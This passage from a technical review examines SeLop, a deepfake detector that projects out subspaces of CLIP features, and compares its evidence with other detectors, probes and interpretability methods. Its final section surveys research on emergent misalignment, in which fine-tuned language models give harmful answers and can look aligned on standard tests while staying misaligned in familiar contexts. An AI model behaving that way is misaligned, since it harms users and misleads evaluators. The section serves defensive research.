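Users of SeLop choose the rank of the subspace and the number of layers to edit. Wang and colleagues tried three values of each. The table orders the nine combinations by the total number of directions removed across the network (rank times layers) and adds the average of the three frame-level AUCs.

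| Rank | Layers | Total directions | Celeb-DF-v2 | DFDC | DFD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 8 | 224 | 0.845 | 0.836 | 0.898 | 0.860 |
| 32 | 8 | 256 | 0.858 | 0.842 | 0.917 | 0.872 |
| 36 | 8 | 288 | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.918 | 0.883 |
| 28 | 12 | 336 | 0.883 | 0.868 | 0.918 | 0.890 |
| **32** | **12** | **384** | **0.901** | **0.853** | **0.926** | **0.893** |
| 36 | 12 | 432 | 0.901 | 0.838 | 0.932 | 0.890 |
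| 28 | 16 | 448 | 0.896 | 0.839 | 0.915 | 0.883 |
| 32 | 16 | 512 | 0.858 | 0.813 | 0.884 | 0.852 |
| 36 | 16 | 576 | 0.819 | 0.713 | 0.849 | 0.794 |

The scores range from 0.819 to 0.901 on Celeb-DF-v2 and from 0.713 to 0.868 on DFDC. These ranges are far larger than SeLop's leads over Forensics-Adapter, which are 0.001 and 0.010. Forensics-Adapter averages 0.892 across the three datasets. The setting in bold, which Wang and colleagues chose for SeLop, averages 0.001 more, and the other eight settings average less.

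The average rises steadily with the total number of directions removed, up to 384, and then falls, so the differences are probably not just noise. Wang and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that removing too few leaves spurious factors in place, while removing too many damages what CLIP learned in pretraining. But the best rank falls as more layers are edited, from 36 with 8 layers to 32 with 12 and 28 with 16. If the spurious factors occupied about 32 dimensions at each layer, as the PCA seemed to suggest, there would be no obvious reason for the best rank to change in this way. The total number of directions removed may matter more than matching the rank to the spurious factors.

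### Choosing settings on the test data

Wang and colleagues compare SeLop with other methods on the datasets in the table above. They set the rank to 32 and the number of layers to 12 after seeing scores on these same datasets, and they mention no separate validation set. They also don't report results from training runs with different random seeds.

The best of several scores tends to be partly due to luck. If nine settings were equally good and each measured AUC had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.009, the highest of the nine would be about 0.013 too high on average. Yermakov and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.009 on Celeb-DF-v2 over five runs of GenD, their CLIP-based detector. SeLop's variation could be larger or smaller, and its settings clearly aren't all equally good, so 0.013 isn't an estimate of the actual bias. It does show that selection could easily produce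 a lead of 0.006.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a set of tests for methods meant to work on unfamiliar data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that such a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, because a user has no labelled data from the environment where it will be used. When they tuned many methods under the same rules, ordinary training did about as well as the specialised methods.

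Yermakov and colleagues found that the validation videos in FaceForensics++ were too similar to the training videos to be useful for choosing their detector's settings. Every version of the detector quickly reached its best validation score, and that score did not predict performance on other datasets. They therefore built a validation set from separate videos in four other collections: FFIW, Celeb-DF++ (an enlarged version of Celeb-DF-v2) and two versions of DeepSpeak.

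This is better than choosing on the test videos, but it still gives the developer some knowledge of the test datasets, because all four collections are among the 14 on which Yermakov and colleagues report results. GenD with CLIP leads Effort by an average of 0.069 on those four and 0.009 on the other ten. Part of this difference may arise because three of the four contain recent fakes on which Effort is weak. Still, the smaller lead is probably closer to what a user should expect on a dataset not used in development.

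### Independent tests of Effort

The retest by Yermakov and colleagues is the broadest independent evaluation of Effort, though they developed a competing detector, GenD. Across the 14 datasets, Effort had an average AUC of 0.885 and Forensics-Adapter 0.884, while the three versions of GenD averaged 0.912 to 0.916. Effort's AUC ranged from 0.982 on DFDM, a set of face swaps from 2022, to 0.644 on the second version of DeepSpeak, from 2025. It was 0.787 on Celeb-DF++, which combines the real videos of Celeb-DF-v2 with fakes from 22 methods.

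Anyone who screens large numbers of mostly genuine videos needs a detector with a low rate of false alarms. With its threshold set to flag only 1% of real videos, Effort caught 47% of the fakes in Celeb-DF-v2, despite an AUC of 0.932 on that dataset, and 4% of the fakes in the second version of DeepSpeak.

*Media Intelligence Platform* (2026) presents a more favourable test, in which Effort ranked first of 19 detectors on 50 real and 50 fake videos from each of ten existing datasets. Effort had a video-level AUC of 0.928, followed by Selimsef FbF at 0.917 and GenConViT at 0.908. These gaps are small for a sample of 1,000 videos. The videos also come from the same kind of research datasets as those in the standard protocol, so the test doesn't show how well Effort would detect fakes that people encounter online.

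### Performance on fakes in circulation

For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected media that users of social networks and a free detection service had flagged as possibly fake during 2024. The collection includes 45 hours of video and 1,975 images, as well as audio, from 88 websites. The researchers then tested open-source detectors on it without training them further.

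| Video detector | AUC on its original test data | AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| FTCN | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Styleflow | 0.95 | 0.51 |

GenConViT nearly matched Effort on the ten research datasets but did only moderately better than chance here. The three image detectors did no better, with AUCs between 0.52 and 0.56. One of them was a linear classifier on frozen CLIP features, so a CLIP encoder alone is not enough to solve the problem.

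The collection probably contains harder cases than the internet as a whole, because people tend to submit what they can't judge for themselves. It also includes kinds of manipulation that FaceForensics++ lacks, such as videos that mix real and fake faces, on which the video detectors' accuracy was 31% lower. Training GenConViT on part of the collection raised its AUC on the rest considerably, to 0.82. The best commercial video detector scored 0.79.

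Tuning can also greatly affect accuracy on images. When Chandra and colleagues fine-tuned the CLIP-based classifier, it labelled every image as fake and was right 63% of the time. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) reached 81% with the same basic approach and better hyperparameters, close to the best commercial detector's 82%. The differences between leading detectors on the standard benchmarks are much smaller than this 18-point gain from tuning.

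For *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) generated more than 500,000 new images with recent deepfake methods. Fewer than half of the detectors they tested had an AUC above 0.60, and ordinary JPEG compression could significantly reduce performance. The weakness on newer material therefore appears in more than one dataset.

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test that includes Effort and covers videos that models generated from scratch. It uses 271 real clips of people speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer, and 2,420 matching fakes from seven video generators. The nine detectors tested were all trained on FaceForensics++. Effort had the lowest AUC, 0.440, and a version of GenD had the highest, 0.697.

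An AUC below 0.5 means that a detector tends to rank real videos as more suspicious than fakes. On clips from Grok Imagine 1.0, Effort's AUC was 0.136, so it misordered 86% of pairs of one real and one fake video. It was clearly responding to some difference between real and fake videos, but in the wrong direction. It may rely on flaws such as compression or blurred edges, which are common in FaceForensics++ fakes but might be rarer in a good generator's output than in old footage.

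This test goes beyond the task SeLop was built for. Wang and colleagues explicitly exclude fully AI-generated images, and a face-swap detector could be useful even if it failed on them. But someone checking a suspicious video usually doesn't know how it was made.

Shykula and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the old training data. They retrained GenD on fakes from one generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, and tested it on different types of scene. Its average AUC over all the generators rose from 0.760 to 0.823, and it reached at least 0.93 on three commercial generators that were not in its training data. However, retraining on fakes from Wan 2.2 barely changed the average, and retraining on fakes from LTX 2.3 lowered it to 0.723.

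None of these evaluations includes SeLop, so its performance on current fakes is unknown. Effort is the closest available comparison, since it also makes a small change to the same CLIP encoder and is trained on the same videos. Its results suggest that a high score on Celeb-DF-v2 or DFDC predicts success on similar face swaps much better than it predicts success on newer kinds of fakes.

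## Testing whether the removed directions are the spurious ones

SeLop detects unfamiliar fakes much better than plain CLIP, but we can't conclude from this that it removed identity, background or any other spurious factor. SeLop also adds trainable parameters and changes the size of the tokens that later blocks receive, and either change could raise the AUC even if the removed directions were not spurious. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes a related problem, the Rashomon effect. If removing property A changes a network's behaviour in the same way as removing property B, we can't tell from the change which property was responsible.

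### The swap experiment

Wang and colleagues report one experiment on the removed directions. They froze the 32-dimensional subspaces that a trained SeLop had learned at its 12 edited layers. They then kept the part of each patch token that SeLop normally deletes and deleted the rest, so that x became QQ^T x instead of (I - QQ^T)x. Only the head could adapt to the change. The table gives frame-level AUCs.

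| Part of the patch tokens kept | Celeb-DF-v1 | Celeb-DF-v2 | DFDC | DFDCP | DFD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (plain CLIP) | 0.781 | 0.763 | 0.742 | 0.761 | 0.828 | 0.775 |
| Removed subspace only | 0.543 | 0.544 | 0.661 | 0.611 | 0.619 | 0.596 |
| Complement only (SeLop) | 0.924 | 0.901 | 0.853 | 0.905 | 0.926 | 0.902 |

They call the middle row near-random and conclude that the subspace mainly contains non-causal features. "Near-random" fits the two Celeb-DF datasets better than DFDC, where the score is only 0.081 below plain CLIP's. The experiment does show that this network cannot detect fakes well from the removed directions alone. The bottom row adds no evidence because it repeats SeLop's benchmark results.

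The experiment's main weakness is that it compares 32 dimensions with 992. On average, a random 32-dimensional subspace contains 3.1% (32/1,024) of a vector's squared length. Keeping so little of every patch token at 12 successive layers might ruin any network whose blocks learned to process complete tokens. The middle row could therefore look much the same with 32 random directions.

The results show a hint of this kind of damage. The AUC fell below plain CLIP's on all five datasets, even though the unprojected class token still carries whatever it gathered from complete patches in the first 12 layers. The later blocks may have obscured useful information with output computed from badly distorted patches. A classifier trained directly on the 32 coordinates Q^T x at each layer would avoid this problem, because it wouldn't depend on the later blocks.

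The table also lacks results for FaceForensics++, the training data. A spurious factor predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere, so if the removed subspace captures one, it should give a high AUC on FaceForensics++ and a low AUC on the other datasets. If the AUC were low on all of them, the subspace would hold a nuisance such as head pose, or nothing relevant.

### Heat maps and t-SNE plots

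Wang and colleagues also present Grad-CAM heat maps for 16 fake images, half from FaceForensics++ and half from other datasets. They say that SeLop makes better use of forgery cues than plain CLIP. But the maps can't show which property of a region SeLop uses. A face swap leaves its traces in and around the face, which is also where identity is visible, so a map centred on the face is consistent with SeLop using either one. Maps for real faces would help show whether SeLop responds to forgery or to faces in general.

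The other pictures are t-SNE plots, which place high-dimensional points on a page so that close neighbours tend to stay close. Real and fake images overlap for plain CLIP and separate for SeLop, which mostly repeats what the AUCs already show. Colouring the points by person would be more useful for checking whether SeLop removed identity.

George, Yeh and colleagues (2026) made such a plot in *From Measurement to Mitigation*, using 20 photographs of each of 80 people. CLIP's features clustered visibly by person, and the clusters disappeared after a projection designed to remove identity. Even this plot is only suggestive, because a two-dimensional picture can hide information that a classifier could find, as the paper's measurements below show.

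### Random subspaces of the same rank

A random-subspace control repeats an intervention with random directions, keeping everything else, including the rank, the same. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) use one in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*. They trained small transformers on sequences generated by hidden "tasks", such as dice with different biases. Three familiar tasks supplied 90% of the training sequences, and many rarer tasks supplied the rest.

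They found one subspace from the average hidden states for the familiar tasks. They then used data from the rarer tasks to find a second subspace, orthogonal to the first, which they expected the network to use for unfamiliar tasks. The table shows how much of the benefit of earlier items in a sequence disappeared when they intervened on each subspace. A figure above 100% means the network predicted worse than it would have without that benefit.

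| Data | First subspace, familiar tasks | First subspace, unfamiliar tasks | Second subspace, familiar tasks | Second subspace, unfamiliar tasks | Random subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211.1% | 12.1% | 4.0% | 95.8% | 2.9% |
| Markov chains | 132.0% | 13.1% | 2.1% | 99.6% | 3.0% |
| Linear regression | 83.6% | -1.0% | 3.0% | 85.4% | 1.9% |

Removing random subspaces had almost no effect, so the number of dimensions removed does not by itself explain the damage. Each chosen subspace also mattered mainly for one kind of task, which is stronger evidence than a large effect alone. However, the intervention on the second subspace subtracted more than the whole component, reversing its sign. An ordinary projection might have had a smaller effect.

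Wang and colleagues don't report a matching random-subspace control for either the swap experiment or SeLop's main result. The control for the swap experiment would keep only random 32-dimensional subspaces and retrain the head. The control for the main result would delete random subspaces instead. Each deletion would leave 96.9% of a patch token's squared length on average, so the AUC would probably stay close to plain CLIP's.

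However, removing subspaces of equal rank can disturb the features by different amounts. The 32 leading principal components of CLIP's patch features hold about 75% of the variance, and removing that much would take about 768 random directions. If SeLop's learned subspaces resemble the leading components, a fairer control would draw 32 random directions from the span of, say, the first 64 components. Even if SeLop clearly beat this control, we would know only that training had found directions that are useful to remove, and these could still be nuisances rather than spurious factors.

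### Testing for identity and background

A more direct test is to train separate classifiers, called probes, to recognise people and backgrounds from the features before and after the projection. Wang and colleagues report no probe for either factor.

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Identity Leakage*, used identity probes on five ordinary deepfake detectors trained on FaceForensics++. They froze each detector and trained a linear classifier to identify people from the input to its last layer. The probes succeeded to varying degrees, even on two datasets outside the detectors' training data. The detectors had therefore encoded information about identity without being trained to recognise people.

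To estimate whether the detectors used this information, Dong and colleagues divided each image into a 16 × 16 grid and split the detector's output into two parts. The first part adds up the effects of showing each cell alone. The second is what remains, which depends on how the cells combine:

I = [f(all cells) - f(no cells)] - Σ_i [f(cell i alone) - f(no cells)]

They treat *I* as a measure of identity because recognising a person depends on the whole face. When used as a fake score, *I* had an AUC between 0.815 and 0.996 on FaceForensics++ but only 0.444 to 0.495 on Celeb-DF, as expected of a spurious factor. But *I* is not specific to identity, because it also includes any other evidence that spans several cells, such as a mismatch in lighting between the face and neck. The Celeb-DF AUCs are also close enough to chance that this evidence may be useless there rather than misleading.

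Identity may not be entirely spurious either. In *SELFI* (2025), a small classifier learned to separate real from fake faces on every dataset tested, using identity features from a frozen face recognition model that had never been trained on deepfakes. A swapped face can mix two people's features, which might make its identity unusual in a way that helps detection. The classifier could also have memorised which people appear in fakes, so the important test is whether it works on new people and new forgery methods.

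SeLop needs a before-and-after test like the one George and colleagues ran. They averaged CLIP's features over each person's photographs, found the main directions in which these averages differ, and projected out 192 of the 512 dimensions. They trained a linear probe to decide whether two photographs show the same person, and tested it on new people. They set the threshold to accept about one in 10,000 pairs of different people. The table shows the share of same-person pairs that the probe accepted.

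| Test photographs | No projection | Projection fitted on the same dataset | Projection fitted on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 19.8% | 13.0% | 10.2% |
| VGGFace2 | 14.1% | 2.3% | 4.6% |

"Removing spurious factors from neural representations with low-rank orthogonal projections" reports that the projection reduces linear access to identity to near chance. This is too strong for CLIP on CelebA. At a threshold meant to accept one in 10,000 pairs of different people, an uninformative probe would accept only about 0.01% of same-person pairs, and the linear probe still accepted more than that. The exact percentages are uncertain because the CelebA test had only about 6,400 pairs of different people, too few to measure an error rate that low. A non-linear probe scored near zero after the projection, but it did worse than the linear probe, so its low score is poor evidence that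 the information is gone.

If removing 192 directions is not enough to remove identity from CLIP's final features, SeLop is unlikely to remove it completely with 32 directions per layer. The comparison is approximate because SeLop uses a larger version of CLIP and edits patch tokens in earlier layers.

Researchers should also probe for unintended losses. George and colleagues found that a linear classifier on CLIP's projected features lost no accuracy on ImageNet. But another test compared a photograph with two others, one of the same person in a different setting and one with a different face in the same setting. After the projection, the image encoders shifted towards matching the person. Removing only identity should have shifted them towards matching the setting, so the projection probably removed information about the setting too.

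The evidence that the identity subspace is the same in different datasets also needs a random control. The leading directions of the subspaces fitted on CelebA and VGGFace2 were nearly parallel, with cosines above 0.99, but two random 192-dimensional subspaces of a 512-dimensional space would contain a pair of directions, one from each, with a cosine of about 0.97.

### Information that the network doesn't use

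A successful probe shows that information is present, not that the network uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a simple example with known weights. A network receives three numbers, i, j and k, and computes three hidden values:

(i + j, i + j + k, k)

Its output is the second value. Probes can read i + j perfectly from the first value and k from the third, but deleting either one leaves the output unchanged. Deleting the first value doesn't remove i + j from the representation, because a linear probe can still recover it by subtracting the third value from the second.

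Something similar can happen in large models. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that probes for spatial information in BAGEL were at least 99.9% accurate at every layer, but intervening on the directions they found had no spatially selective effect. In Chameleon-7B, the probe was just as accurate, and intervening on a single direction did work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses and then testing them with interventions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, adds that a probe may succeed by detecting something merely correlated with the property, such as word frequency when the property is part of speech.

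One way to check the removal is to apply it to a network that never used the factor. Accuracy should stay the same, so any drop indicates that the removal damaged something else. JSE was the only method to pass such a test on BERT, as described earlier. A similar test for faces could use a detector trained on data where identity couldn't predict the label. Removing nothing would also pass, so this test works best alongside a probe for the factor.

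### Data with a known answer

The clearest test uses data in which the researcher knows the spurious direction, such as JSE's toy data. For SeLop, researchers could plant a shortcut in real videos by adding a faint tint to 95% of the fakes and 5% of the real videos in the training set, then reversing the link at test time. If SeLop removes shortcuts, its AUC should hardly change. The earlier analysis of the classification loss suggests that the AUC would fall, because relying on the tint lowers the training loss.

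Existing data also allow a partial check. Sood (2025), in *One Concept at a Time*, proposes estimating a concept's directions from pairs of inputs that differ in little else. FaceForensics++ contains such pairs because each fake has a real source video. Let δ be the difference between a patch token in a fake frame and the matching token in the original. The share of this difference that SeLop's projection deletes is:

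‖Q^T δ‖² / ‖δ‖²

For a random 32-dimensional subspace, the average share is 3.1%. If SeLop works as described, the share should be small for real-fake differences and much larger for differences between real videos of different people. Pairs from Face2Face and NeuralTextures are most suitable, because those methods change the expression but keep the person's identity.

Sood also recommends estimating the subspace separately from two halves of the pairs and checking that the results agree. If they don't, or if the directions mostly follow an unrelated property, the researcher should conclude that the representation has no clean subspace for the concept. SeLop doesn't allow for this outcome, because it always deletes 32 directions at each edited layer. Training it several times and comparing the subspaces would at least show whether it finds the same subspaces each time.

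### Fine-tuning without a projection

SeLop's benefit may also come simply from changing CLIP slightly. The best evidence for this is GenD, a detector by Yermakov and colleagues that changes only the head and CLIP's normalisation layers, which rescale each token, then multiply each coordinate by a learned factor and add a learned constant. These layers contain about 0.03% of the network's parameters, roughly a quarter as many as SeLop trains.

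The next table shows video-level AUCs after training on FaceForensics++, averaged over five runs. The full version of GenD also scales the class token to unit length and adds two losses, one that pulls together features with the same label and one that spreads all features out.

| What training changes | Celeb-DF-v2 | DFDC | Average of 14 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 0.746 | 0.753 | 0.760 |
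| Head and normalisation layers | 0.938 | 0.854 | 0.903 |
| Full GenD | 0.946 | 0.864 | 0.912 |

Tuning the normalisation layers with the ordinary classification loss, without removing a subspace, comes within 0.010 of SeLop's video-level AUC on Celeb-DF-v2 and within 0.023 on DFDC. Most of SeLop's gain over plain CLIP could therefore come from adapting the network slightly, though the comparison between the two methods is inexact because their training and test data differ.

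Tuning normalisation layers is not a perfect control, because a factor near zero can suppress a coordinate. Yermakov and colleagues also tested BitFit, which changes only the constants that a network's layers add and so cannot directly scale anything down. In a comparison on 13 datasets, these were the average AUCs with an ordinary head and loss:

| Method | Celeb-DF-v2 | Average of 13 datasets |
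|---|---|---|
| Head only | 0.788 | 0.761 |
| BitFit | 0.953 | 0.909 |
| Normalisation layers | 0.931 | 0.908 |
| LoRA | 0.941 | 0.919 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.655 | 0.579 |

Three different small changes give nearly the same average, while retraining the whole network does worse than leaving it frozen. BitFit scores slightly higher than SeLop on Celeb-DF-v2. LoRA's result is notable because Effort beat LoRA in its developers' tests on generated images. The released version of Effort averages 0.893 on these 13 datasets, so the training procedure may matter as much as the choice of directions.

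These results don't rule out that SeLop's projection helps. To measure its contribution, researchers would need to train SeLop, BitFit and normalisation tuning on the same frames, with the same image alterations and the same rule for choosing settings.

Yermakov and colleagues' experiment on paired data suggests a way to test specifically for shortcuts. Their detectors generalised better when each fake in the training set had its real counterpart. Without the pairs, training AUC rose faster while validation AUC declined, as one would expect if the network were learning which people or backgrounds appear in the fakes. The same pattern appeared with CLIP and with two other training datasets.

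If SeLop removes such shortcuts, its performance should drop less than that of the other methods when the pairs are missing. That result would be good evidence for its claimed mechanism, while an equal drop would suggest that it works like other light fine-tuning. The standard training set is less informative because its pairs leave few such shortcuts to remove.

### Interventions that create their own effect

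Interventions are stronger evidence than probes, but they can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied activation patching, the interchange intervention described earlier. For a single unit direction v, patching from input A into input B gives:

x_B + (v · x_A - v · x_B) v

Makelov and colleagues show that the output can then change as though B had A's value of some feature, even if the network does not store the feature along v. Suppose that the output equals the second of two coordinates, and that x_A = (1, 0) and x_B = (-1, 0). The first coordinate distinguishes the inputs but is "disconnected", because later layers ignore it. The second is "dormant", because it can change the output but has the same value for both inputs.

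If v = (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the two coordinate axes, patching from A into B gives (0, 1), and the output changes from 0 to 1. The patch uses the difference in the first coordinate to activate the second, creating a connection that the network did not use before.

Deleting v can create a connection in the same way:

| Input | Before | After deleting v | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
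| A | (1, 0) | (0.5, -0.5) | 0 | -0.5 |
| B | (-1, 0) | (-0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |

The output can distinguish A from B only after the projection. If the first coordinate held traces of forgery, this projection would improve a detector without removing anything spurious, and SeLop's training loss would reward it.

Makelov and colleagues found the illusion in a language model that had to complete a sentence with the right name. An optimised direction in the hidden activations of one MLP block seemed to encode the position of a name, although earlier work had found that the block contributed very little to the task. The hidden activations typically have four times as many dimensions as the block's output. At least three quarters of those dimensions are therefore disconnected from the output, so the illusion can arise in many ways.

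They also found a direction that did encode the position, and confirmed its role with further experiments. This direction was in the residual stream, the running representation to which each block adds its output. They argue that patching there is less prone to the illusion. SeLop also edits the residual stream, so a direction completely disconnected from the output is less likely. Later blocks could still respond only weakly to some directions, and a projection could move information from those directions into ones that affect the output more.

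In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition of an illusion is so broad that it covers even intuitive and desirable explanations, including some that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how the directions were trained and evaluated.

The objection to the definition has some force, because the network can use a direction that has a large disconnected part. Suppose instead that x_A = (1, 1) and x_B = (-1, -1), with the output again equal to the second coordinate. Patching along the same v turns x_B into x_A exactly, and the output changes because x_A and x_B differ in the second coordinate. Patching the second coordinate alone distinguishes this case from the illusion, since it changes the output from -1 to 1 here but has no effect in the earlier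 example. Subspace interventions can therefore still be useful, but a change in the output needs this kind of follow-up.

As another safeguard, *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) suggests choosing subspaces that contain little information about each other. In the illusory example, the components along v and along the perpendicular direction (0.71, -0.71) are both 0.71 for A and both -0.71 for B. Each component determines the other, so changing only one produces a combination that never occurs naturally. For SeLop, one could test how well the remaining 992 dimensions predict the 32 that it removes. Accurate prediction would make the effects of the removal harder to interpret, but wouldn't prove them illusory.

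### Mixing parts from different examples

In real data, spurious and causal factors are correlated, which complicates this last test and the use of probes. Suppose the background matches the bird in 90% of photographs, and a projection removes the background perfectly while keeping the bird. A probe can still predict the background from the bird with 90% accuracy, so the projection would seem to have failed. If both backgrounds are equally common, the bird provides 0.53 bits of information about the background, out of a possible 1 bit.

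*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* addresses this with a counterfactual measure. It splits a language model's representation H into a part in the concept subspace, H_∥, and a perpendicular part, H_⊥, then considers a distribution in which the two vary independently, as if H_∥ came from one example and H_⊥ from another. In the bird example, this breaks the link between bird and background, so the information H_⊥ provides about the background falls from 0.53 bits to 0. If some information remained, the subspace would have missed part of the concept.

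The measure also checks whether the subspace contains too much. Let C be the concept and X the word that the model produces. Under the paper's independence assumptions, the information lost by deleting H_∥ when C has the value c is:

I(X; H | C = c) - I(X; H_⊥ | C = c) = I(X; H_∥ | C = c)

I(X; H | C = c) is the information that H provides about X among cases where the concept has value c. The right-hand side should be zero, because a clean concept subspace contains no information about the word beyond the concept itself. For example, a subspace that mixed grammatical number with topic would fail this check even if removing it erased number completely.

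A similar exchange would test SeLop's subspaces in plain CLIP. Take two real photographs of different people, and give the patch tokens of one the removed components of the other:

(I - QQ^T)x_1 + QQ^T x_2

If the subspaces hold identity, exchanging them between images of two people should tend to make a face classifier trained on CLIP's output recognise the second person instead of the first. A good forgery classifier's score should change little. Exchanging random subspaces of the same rank should affect the recognised identity much less.

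## Removing spurious directions from language models

In a language model, the unwanted factor is often a concept, such as a person's gender or a tendency to give harmful advice. The projection is the same as before, and researchers usually test it by looking at how the model responds to prompts unlike its training data. The directions are easier to check than those in a face detector, because a person can read the texts that activate each one.

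### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can change its behaviour far outside that task. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code or give bad financial advice also starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. Their method, CAFT, works as follows:

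1. Find candidate directions with principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a representation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. A person inspects the texts that activate each candidate and selects those that represent an unwanted concept.
2. Make the selected directions span the columns of Q, and apply I - QQ^T to the model's representations throughout fine-tuning.
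3. Take the projection away and run the fine-tuned model normally.

JSE and SeLop keep their projections at inference, but CAFT can drop its projection after training because the projection also applies to the gradients. If h is the original representation, the later layers receive h′ = (I - QQ^T)h. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to h′, the gradient with respect to h is (I - QQ^T)g, which has no component in the removed subspace. Strengthening the concept in the earlier layers therefore doesn't lower the loss during training.

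The next layer does not learn to use the concept either. Suppose it is linear with weights W, and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. Each step of plain gradient descent changes W by a multiple of δh′^T, and h′^T Q = 0, so WQ does not change during fine-tuning. For example, suppose an intended feature and an unwanted one both match the label in all the fine-tuning data, and a classifier starts with zero weight on each. Ordinary training would give both features nonzero weight. If the unwanted feature is projected out during training, its weight stays at zero, so it does not affect the classifier's output even after the projection is removed.

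This protection is incomplete in a full network, because changes to earlier layers can still alter the concept's strength as a side effect. A person also has to recognise the concept, whereas SeLop uses the classification loss to choose the directions.

Casademunt and colleagues tested CAFT on emergent misalignment and on two multiple-choice tasks with a spurious cue. CAFT reduced misaligned responses about tenfold without hurting performance on the training task or requiring changes to the training data.

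### Misalignment can return

A later method penalises unwanted features instead of deleting them. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, compare a model before and after a fine-tuning run that makes it misaligned. They select a small set of SAE features that changed between the two and that also affect misaligned behaviour when adjusted directly. They then fine-tune the original model again with a penalty on those features. For a feature that misalignment strengthens, the penalty at each token is:

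max(0, z - z_base)²

Here z is the feature's activation in the model being trained, and z_base is its activation in a frozen copy of the original model. If z_base is 2, the penalty is 1 when z rises to 3 and 0 when z falls to 1. The model can therefore use the feature as much as it did before.

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and datasets of about 5,900 examples, most of them bad advice in a single field such as finance or law. The aim was to teach the model the bad advice without making it misaligned elsewhere, which is harder than preserving a harmless skill. The penalty reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across six domains when it used features found in the finance data. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the fine-tuning task fell by a relative 4.1%.

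When fine-tuning continued for much longer, misalignment returned despite the penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found evidence that the model had begun to use other features or layers for the same purpose. CAFT may have the same weakness, because a projection blocks only the directions in Q, and the model can still lower the fine-tuning loss by producing the same answers in other ways.

Changing the training data is a strong alternative to projection for language models, as rebalancing is for images. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compares several defences and concludes that mixing carefully selected safety examples into the fine-tuning data currently works best. Steering the model along a precomputed "persona" direction and penalising departures from the original model's outputs each reduced misalignment by about 95%. But the output penalty prevented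 the model from learning harder tasks that required it to depart from its original behaviour.

Measured misalignment also depends on the test prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that a model could appear aligned on standard questions but remain misaligned in contexts resembling its training data after any of three common remedies: diluting the bad data with harmless data, fine-tuning on good examples afterwards, or adding special instructions to the training prompts. The study's conclusions don't cover projection, but the low rates reported for CAFT and BLOCK-EM would be more convincing if they also held in such contexts.

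### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use SAE features to correct a classifier that has already learned a shortcut. An SAE writes a representation x as:

x = Σ_i f_i(x) v_i + b + ε(x)

Each v_i is a unit vector, f_i(x) is the strength of feature i, b is a constant, and ε(x) is the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. Only a few f_i are non-zero for any given input. Marks and colleagues' SAEs have 64 times as many features as the representation has dimensions, so the v_i can't all be perpendicular.

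Deleting a feature means setting its activation f_i(x) to zero, which differs from an orthogonal projection. Suppose two features have directions v_1 = (1, 0) and v_2 = (0.6, 0.8), and x = 2v_1 + v_2 = (2.6, 0.8). Setting the first feature to zero leaves (0.6, 0.8), which is v_2. Projecting out v_1 leaves (0, 0.8), so it also removes part of the second feature. This happens even when the first feature is inactive and setting it to zero would change nothing.

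Marks and colleagues' procedure, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy on its training data, and keep the features with large effects.
2. Have a person inspect these features and mark the ones that are irrelevant to the task.
3. Set the marked features to zero.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same data.

The test of SHIFT used the biographies described earlier, with only male professors and female nurses in the training set. Gender and profession were therefore perfectly correlated, so the labels alone could not distinguish a profession classifier from a gender classifier. In SHIFT, a person supplies the missing information.

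The classifier was a linear head on Pythia-70M, a small language model. The first step found 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women. The table shows results on a balanced test set of male and female professors and nurses. The middle column gives the share of predictions that match the person's gender. A classifier that ignores gender would score 50%.

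| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Match with gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

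SHIFT with further training performed nearly as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. The further training could have taught the classifier to use gender again, since gender still predicted every training label, but the classifier's predictions matched gender slightly less often afterwards. Choosing features by human judgement also worked at least as well as choosing them with gender labels. Using single neurons worked much less well, and Marks and colleagues could interpret almost none of them.

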